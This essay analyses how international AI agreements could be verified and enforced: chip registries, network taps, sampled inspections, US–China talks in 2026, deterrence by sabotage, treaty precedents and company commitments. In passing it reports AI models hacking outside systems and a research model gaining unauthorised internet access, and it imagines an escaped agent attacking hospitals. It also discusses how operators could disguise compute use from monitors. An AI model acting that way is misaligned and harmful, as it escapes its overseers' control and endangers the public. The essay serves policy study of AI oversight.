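Counting chips doesn't show whether a registered data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The most direct solution would be a meter inside each chip that counted its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to falsify the figures. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another 4 years.

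Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner because technicians could add them to existing data centres. A *network tap* copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, while optical taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the boundary and $20–150 million inside. Kokotajlo similarly estimates a few billion dollars for the first round of equipment, then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

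*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper hosted by MIRI, explains how inspectors could use the recordings. In simplified form, the process has four steps:

1. Taps and other devices record what the chips send and receive.
2. The data centre commits to its records, so it can't change them later without the inspectors noticing.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of the records.
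4. Computers in an isolated facility repeat the sampled calculations and compare the results with the records.

Several different kinds of computer would repeat each calculation to protect against a hidden flaw in one of them. Inspectors would add up the recorded work to see whether any large amount of computing time was missing. Afterwards, the facility would wipe the computers' memory. The paper links to a first test of memory wiping from Amodo Design.

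Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of records. Suppose they check 1% of records and recognise every false one they check. They would then have a 63% chance of discovering a violation that leaves 100 false records (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a chance above 99% if it leaves 500. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the taps miss nothing. Cankaya expects that taps inside a data centre would at first have to record only a sample of the traffic, because there is too much to record in full.

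A less intrusive method is to judge what chips are doing from patterns in their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when operators weren't trying to fool them. No one has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise what their chips are doing.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 computing jobs broke the rules, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both violations and jobs that comply would flag 9 or 10 of the violations and about 50 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. The alarms would be useful for deciding where to look more closely, but a government that accused a rival on this evidence alone would usually be wrong.

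### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector who could read everything in a data centre might learn how to copy a company's models, see its customers' data or discover how an army uses AI. A state that refuses such an inspection may be hiding a violation or only protecting legitimate secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this conflict between inspection and secrecy the central political challenge for some agreements.

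One proposal combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre with a "mutually verified" data centre that both sides have examined. The verified centre would analyse sensitive records and release only the conclusion. In a safety test, for example, both governments could approve the testing program in advance, the developer could supply the model in encrypted form, and the inspectors would learn only whether the model had passed.

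The inspectors would also need proof that the developer had submitted the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested code and weights match those used in training or everyday use. They warn that the science of testing AI models is still immature, so even a perfectly confidential test could miss a dangerous ability.

The harder problem is that each side may suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It uses passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable and contain no electronics that could secretly alter the data. When the two sides need random numbers, they use a "coin-flip" protocol. Usually in such protocols, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the result,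 so neither side can control it.

Cankaya expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus some fairly cheap parts. Governments could easily afford that before reaching any agreement. Other engineers could then try to attack the device, though a working demonstration would not prove that it could withstand a state's intelligence service.

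Perfect security may be unnecessary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state that secretly breaks an agreement wants to stay in it, so a good chance of detection can deter it if exposure would do it enough harm. The argument doesn't cover a state that expects to win before anyone can respond, because that state no longer cares about exposure.

Another way to protect secrets is to restrict what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still send text to customers but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would never need to see any code. Ansari is less optimistic because new training methods need far less communication between chips.

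Inspectors could also leave most businesses and universities alone if they checked only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are the only projects Baker and colleagues consider. But even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of their 16-bit capacity would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty. MIRI would also register clusters of just over 16 chips. The RAND paper is therefore good evidence that states could one day verify a limit on the largest projects, but much weaker evidence that they could verify MIRI's limits.

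Some monitoring hardware would also give its controllers power over other countries. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working can enforce a treaty, but whoever issues the permission could shut down chips that another country's economy depends on. The IAEA has no comparable power over its members' reactors. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Ansari still expects many states to refuse, particularly those that import all their chips.

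### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Methods that depend on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, need the least preparation and could reveal activity that no device was monitoring. An engineer might know about an unregistered data centre or falsified records, for example. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential programmes that let staff report violations to inspectors without publishing trade or military secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents.

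A large project has many potential informants, but a few carefully chosen researchers might keep a secret for years. A government can also threaten an informant's family or stop the informant from leaving the country. Whistleblowing may therefore work better against a company in a country with independent courts than against a secret state project, the case that most worries treaty designers. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

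National intelligence agencies don't need the other side's consent and could use satellites, intercepted messages and informants to look for hidden sites. But their findings are hard to use in a formal dispute, because an agency may be unwilling to explain how it knows something and other countries can't easily check the claim.

### How soon verification could be ready

Harack and colleagues estimate which kinds of agreement states could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

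| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Detect and respond to computing emergencies** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate computation in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

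The founders of Forethought's proposed joint project would pool resources, so they could already verify much of what they had promised one another. The project's limit on outside training would be harder to check, because it requires regulating other data centres. Plan A and MIRI's halt both depend on such regulation from the start.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about an immediate halt than Harack and colleagues, but the two reports probably disagree less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, that treaties may have to cover that work, and that inspectors must not learn the secrets. MIRI's proposed halt would give inspectors direct access to sites and code, which Scher and Thiergart say can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If so, an early agreement is technically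 possible, but only between governments willing to reveal far more than they do now.

Estimates of the time needed also differ because people have different equipment in mind. Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A is one or two years away. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years. The device would be a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Adding together Ansari's figures for development and deployment gives between five and a half and eight years for meters built into new chips to become widespread. Ansari found no prototype of a system that lets training runs start only when several governments have signed with cryptographic keys, and rated the idea speculative.

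### Better algorithms and scattered training

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will have fallen by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 by the time built-in meters are widespread. A meter with a limit fixed at the factory would be useless by then. The parties would need a secure way to lower the limits on chips already in use, which would also give more power to whoever controls the updates.

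Training compute is an incomplete measure of danger. Developers can improve an existing model with less than 1% of its original training compute, teach a small model to imitate a large one, or get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. Inspectors would therefore have to test models and monitor their use as well as measure training runs. Testing and monitoring both require more access to secrets.

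Distributed training could also make compliance harder to check. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. Harack and colleagues assume that it will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellite images and electricity records would be less useful for monitoring many small sites, so inspectors would have to rely much more on tracking chips.

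The scholar Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computers in general. Ansari takes this objection seriously and thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Tracking chips from the factory would still work for a while, because even distributed training needs hardware that few companies can make. This may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

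The chip records are more urgent than the rest of the system because governments can install taps in a data centre years after it opens, but they can't go back and record chips as they leave the factory. Every year without a registry adds to the number of chips that inspectors will later have to trace from sales records.

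## Getting rival states to agree and to keep the agreement

Inspectors can use chip records and network taps only if governments let them in. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI system may be or gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres. Governments have instead set up several forums for discussing AI, and China and the United States have made each other a few promises.

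### Existing bodies and their powers

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Publish assessments of the evidence |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All UN members | Hold meetings and publish a non-binding summary |
| **UN Security Council** | 15 states, five with a veto | Issue binding orders, unless a permanent member objects |
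| **China's AI cooperation organisation** | States that choose to join | Coordinate rules and share technology |
| **US–China AI dialogue** | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **US–China incident channel** | The two governments | Pass on warnings |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. It wanted the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so in the July 2026 report the panel could warn governments against waiting too long for evidence but could not tell them to limit training. The panel also has no power to obtain data from companies. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, which makes the US government less likely to treat the panel's findings as common ground.

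The Security Council could in theory order states to stop a dangerous project, but it cannot restrain the two countries that matter most, China and the United States, because each can veto its resolutions. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 to coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in AI. It now seems to exist. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a foreign journalist said at a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September that China had recently founded it, and the spokesman did not dispute this in his reported answer. The journalist also suggested that the new talks with Washington followed the American focus on safety and warnings more than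 China's broader programme. The spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel. The two governments therefore disagree about where AI rules should be made as well as what they should contain.

### What China and the United States agreed in 2026

The bilateral talks grew out of trade negotiations. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue, which held its first session during trade talks on 20–23 September. They planned another session by the end of November. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in the week of the September talks, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

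The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "super intelligence" in its new official sense of any AI. It also said both sides had agreed to adopt the term, but Chinese official reports still call the subject artificial intelligence.

The incident channel has no published rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking foreign hospitals. An early call from Beijing would help most, but officials with no written duty to call might wait and hope to fix the problem quietly.

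Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. Such a line is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

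When President Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to less on AI than Bessent had expected. He had said before the meeting that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

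The official Chinese account does not mention this military rule. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. A longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds only that Trump named superintelligence as one area for more cooperation.

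Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military rule would work. None of these accounts of the meeting mentions shared testing methods or a finished alert channel. It is also unclear whether the formal dialogue held its second session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for that month.

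The firmest precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The 2026 understanding would cover much more if China confirmed it, but it would not limit AI development. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a person had made a military decision or had only approved a machine's.

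The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The subject would be modest, but each government could apply any agreed requirements to its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

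### When cheating pays

A simple game shows why a government might sign a limit on AI and then break it. The numbers are invented and measure how much a government values each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 10. Cheating is worth 14 if nobody detects it and −6 if somebody does, because the cheat then loses the agreement and pays a penalty. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

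14(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 14 − 20*p*

This is more than 10 only if *p* is below 20%, so inspectors who would catch one violation in four could deter both sides from cheating.

Now suppose leaders believe that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will dominate the world, so undetected cheating is worth 50. The average value of cheating becomes 50 − 56*p*, and cheating is the better choice unless the chance of detection is at least about 71%, so the same inspectors and equipment are no longer enough to deter it.

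Fear of AI has the opposite effect. Suppose the winner might lose control of its system, and leaders value that outcome at −100:

| What leaders believe about winning | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| A modest advantage | 14 | 20% |
| Dominance, with no danger | 50 | 71% |
| Dominance, with a 10% chance of losing control | 35 | 61% |
| Dominance, with a 20% chance of losing control | 20 | 38% |
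| Dominance, with a 27% chance of losing control | 9.5 | None |

In the last case, restraint is the better choice even if nobody is watching. Changing leaders' minds about the danger can therefore do as much as years of work on inspection, but only if minds change on both sides. If one government fears losing control of AI and the other trusts its own engineers to keep it, the second still has a strong reason to cheat. The need to persuade both governments is the best argument for sharing test results and for a scientific panel that cannot give orders.

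A harsher penalty could make up for weak inspection, but it would have to be extreme. With a prize of 50 and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be −150 instead of −6. Slow projects are easier to deter because inspectors get several chances to find them. If the chance of detection is 10% a year, a five-year project has a 41% chance of being detected (1 − 0.9⁵). That risk would deter a government seeking a modest advantage but not one seeking dominance.

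### Distrust and the American lead

Restraint is worth 10 only if the other side also holds back. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival is secretly winning, and values losing the race at −50. Restraint is then worth only 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). If the payoffs from cheating are the same as in the first version of the game, the chance of detection needed to deter this government from cheating rises from 20% to 50%.

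AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists disputes between China and the United States over access to advanced chips, alleged copying of technology and the regulation of AI. The chip dispute was still unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the Chinese models that attackers use "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defence against them.

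A lead creates a separate problem, because a country that expects to win has less reason to stop. Suppose winning an open race is worth 50, losing it is worth −50, and restraint is worth 10. A country with a 70% chance of winning values the race at 20, so it prefers to race. Its rival values the race at −20 and would much rather have an agreement. If both also believe that a race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100, the race's value to the leader falls to −4, and the leader also prefers restraint. It would then need a chance of winning above 87.5% to prefer racing.

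Trump's public position is closer to the first case. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News, and he played down the need to slow development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

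The American lead also makes the terms harder to settle. A freeze at present levels would leave China permanently behind, much as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would leave it. A common ceiling above both countries' present level would let China catch up, but the United States would have to give up an advantage that it considers a defence. A compromise might let each country keep its present share of the world's computing power but give China some other benefit, such as better access to chips for permitted uses. The United States will have the most to offer while its lead is large, but it will also feel the least need to make an offer then.

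### Ratification and changes of leader

An American president can sign a treaty but needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. For example, President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China also signed but has never ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States and China, have ratified it, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

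The United States can join an agreement more quickly than by ratifying a treaty. In 1972 Congress approved the first Soviet–American limits on offensive nuclear missiles by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A president can also make a political commitment without any vote, as Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in May 2018.

Formal treaties are hard to conclude, yet they offer limited protection against a change of leader. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President Trump withdrew it from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without asking the Senate. Trump's present term ends in January 2029, the year Plan A's fictional deal begins, so Chinese negotiators have to consider what the next president will do. Xi has no term limit, but American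 negotiators have to consider how much of China's policy depends on him.

Ordinary legislation may be more durable. If Congress wrote limits on training into law, a president who left the agreement would still need Congress to repeal them. A president could enforce the law half-heartedly, but companies that ignored it would still face a legal risk.

### Negotiation takes years

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force |
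|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial nuclear test ban** | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| **START I, on nuclear arsenals** | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| **Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer** | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
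| **Comprehensive test ban** | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet |
| **New START** | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

Even New START, the quickest of these, took 21 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about seven in that time. A compute threshold that negotiators chose in the first week would be far too high by the time the treaty took effect.

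The faster agreements had particular advantages. New START replaced an expiring treaty whose inspection methods both sides already knew. The Montreal Protocol followed a general convention of 1985, and chemical companies were developing substitutes for the gases it restricted. After years of deadlock, negotiators settled the partial test ban in about ten days in July 1963 because they left underground tests out of the ban, the part that would have required inspectors on the rival states' territory.

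Governments could similarly reach an AI agreement sooner by first signing the promises that need little inspection, such as warning each other of serious incidents, and leaving limits on training until later. But they might then never agree to those limits. The partial test ban moved nuclear testing underground, where it continued for decades.

Drafters could also make a treaty easier to update. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten limits on gases that the treaty already covers without each state ratifying the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing members binds them all. An AI treaty could let members tighten training thresholds the same way. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it. This could cover a gap like the one between the signing of the Chemical Weapons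 Convention in January 1993 and its entry into force in April 1997. Even a provisional freeze on the largest AI training runs would keep the systems under negotiation from changing every month.

### States with no seat

An agreement between two governments could take effect sooner than one among 163, but it would need help from countries that had no part in writing it. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, Taiwan makes most AI chips, and other states could host data centres or hidden projects.

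Taiwan is in the weakest position. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua. If AI limits become part of a wider bargain, Taiwan may fear that China and the United States will decide its future as well as its chip exports.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. India refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI agreement could offer cheap access to approved models and a vote on some questions. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote in its main conference. China and the United States are unlikely to let such a conference set their training limits, but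 it could decide how to share benefits or choose some of the inspectors.

### Sanctions and exclusion from trade

Once inspectors find a violation, other states need a way to punish the violator. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 204 uses of sanctions and judged 34% at least partly successful. Other scholars think even that figure is too high. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would probably resist sanctions more stubbornly than most.

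Exclusion from trade worked better in the Montreal Protocol, which barred members from trading the restricted gases with countries outside the treaty. Every UN member eventually joined. But countries could buy substitutes for those gases, and nobody expected the gases to decide the balance of power.

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold from a state that breaks an AI agreement, but the United States already withholds the best ones from China. It cannot threaten a penalty that is already in force, so it would first have to relax the controls in return for compliance. China may not want that offer for long. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy, because China is building its own industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips is still a valuable reward, but it will become less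 valuable as Chinese factories improve.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But China and Russia rejected the result as invalid, and a voting rule of this kind cannot ensure that major economies apply the penalties it restores.

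### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence, which needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

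They want governments to strengthen it by making clear which actions would bring which response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on trust or ratification. Unlike the destruction of data centres under Plan A, it also doesn't require anyone to place hardware within a rival's reach.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the other side finishes its project. In the game with a prize of 50, suppose rivals always detect cheating but their sabotage works only half the time. Cheating is then worth 22 on average (half of 50 minus half of 6), more than twice the value of restraint. Rivals can deter cheating only if the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that sabotage works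 is at least 71%.

Sabotage is a hard way to stop a rival's AI development. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and progress may come from a new algorithm that doesn't change how a data centre looks from outside. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, yet Iran had many more installed a few years later. Governments that fear sabotage will also hide, scatter and fortify their data centres, which makes inspection harder.

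Sabotage could also start a war. Neither China nor the United States has said how much progress would justify an attack, and leaders who receive a false alarm may have little time to check it. If a training run fails because of an ordinary fault, its owner may blame a rival. Bombing a data centre in either country would be an attack on a nuclear power. These risks might frighten both governments into negotiating, and the threat of sabotage is more useful for that purpose than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

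### If the agreement breaks down

AI Futures Project estimates, based on judgement rather than measured rates, that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously declining within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 7% a year. The chance that the agreement avoids both outcomes would then be 71% after five years, 25% after twenty and about 12% after thirty, so a halt that needs several decades would probably fail before it achieved its purpose.

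The risk probably varies from year to year. Suppose it is 4% in most years but 14% in each of three years when a new American president takes office. The ten-year total is almost the same, about 52%, but the parties would know when the risk was highest and could schedule reviews before each election. The risk may also rise over time as better algorithms make hidden projects more dangerous.

An agreement can break down gradually. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear sites under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, its limits had gone almost six years without the inspections meant to support them.

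Well-drafted exit rules could reduce the damage when a government decides to leave openly:

- **Notice:** the departing state would wait a year, during which inspectors stay and its chips remain in registered data centres.
- **Partial suspension:** a state that discovers a violation could suspend one matching obligation instead of abandoning the whole agreement.
- **Separate agreements:** the incident channel and the promise of human control over weapons would continue if the limits on training lapsed.
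- **Limits on stockpiles:** the parties would avoid building up so many chips that the race resumes much faster than before.

A state leaving most arms-control treaties could have gained little during a year's notice, because missiles take years to build. In AI, a year might be long enough for one side to win. A notice period therefore protects the other parties only if the departing state cannot start large training runs until the period ends, and inspectors can confirm this. These rules would not restrain a government that cheats in secret, since it would never give notice. The other parties would need to detect the cheating early and to have agreed beforehand what to do in the first few days.

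## Binding the companies that build the systems

Governments would sign an AI treaty, but companies own most of the models and data centres it would limit. A treaty usually creates duties only for the states that join it, so each state must then pass laws to bind its own companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless its terms take effect automatically or Congress has passed a law to implement it.

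The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how slow this second step can be. The United States joined in April 1997, but Congress did not apply the treaty to companies until October 1998, and international inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A government that signed an AI agreement without a law applying it to companies might have no legal way to stop a company's training run. Congress could also pass the domestic law first, binding American companies while talks with China continue.

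### Six ways to bind a company

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What happens on breach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pledge** | Nobody, though staff, customers and the press can apply pressure | Bad publicity | The company can withdraw it |
| **Audit** | A regulator if a law requires the audit, otherwise the company's board | A critical report, and a penalty only if the law sets one | The company usually pays the auditor |
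| **Licence** | A regulator | Loss of the licence, fines, or prosecution for working without one | The regulator may depend on the company's expertise |
| **Mandatory waiting period** | A regulator with access to records of internal use | Fines or a court order | Outsiders can't easily see internal use |
| **Liability** | Courts, when injured people or state attorneys general sue | Damages | It comes after the harm |
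| **Public ownership** | The government, as owner | Dismissal of the managers | The government supervises itself |

A licence is the strongest of these ways to bind a private company, because the regulator can refuse permission before any harm occurs. But its effectiveness depends on the regulator's own knowledge. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

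Liability can deter companies from taking risks even where no specific rule exists, but only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model early would earn a company $4 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a company that had to pay for any damage in full would wait. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $200 billion, its expected loss is only $2 billion, so it would release the model.

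Public ownership lets a government stop a project without proving that anyone broke a rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will follow its own rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that publicly owned American facilities broke pollution and drinking-water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties.

### The White House accord

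On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" in the government's new sense of any AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

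The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
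| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

If a company has no auditor by 1 January, no public authority can fine it or suspend its training runs for breaking the accord. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The White House could still informally pressure a company, since the government buys AI systems and controls exports, but a company on good terms with the president might escape that pressure.

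A company could also meet every deadline without making its models any safer. The auditors have no deadline of their own, and they report to a committee of the company's board. Nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a training run.

The accord may still help prepare for a law, because it would give each company a safety team and an auditor that a regulator could later supervise. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but they disagree with parts of the administration about how soon. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

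### What one company can do alone

Two weeks before the accord, Sacks had argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). OpenAI had already done so once, announcing on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before staff can use it and another before release.

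OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

These decisions show that a company can stop work to repair its own safeguards and can give up a release. But OpenAI alone decided when to start again, and its business continued in the meantime. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented a new personal assistant and other products to developers. Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safeguard that depends on executives' judgement can fail when the executives themselves dismiss warnings.

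OpenAI's rivals continued their work during the delay. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among leading models. OpenAI had planned its own release for that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay of several weeks did not stop OpenAI from competing, though a delay of a year might have.

Anthropic has taken similar steps. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it postponed training its next model from November to at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He also points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month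 lead would lose half of it by delaying six weeks.

The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A law requiring all of them to slow down would avoid that problem.

### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's three main claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down would help.

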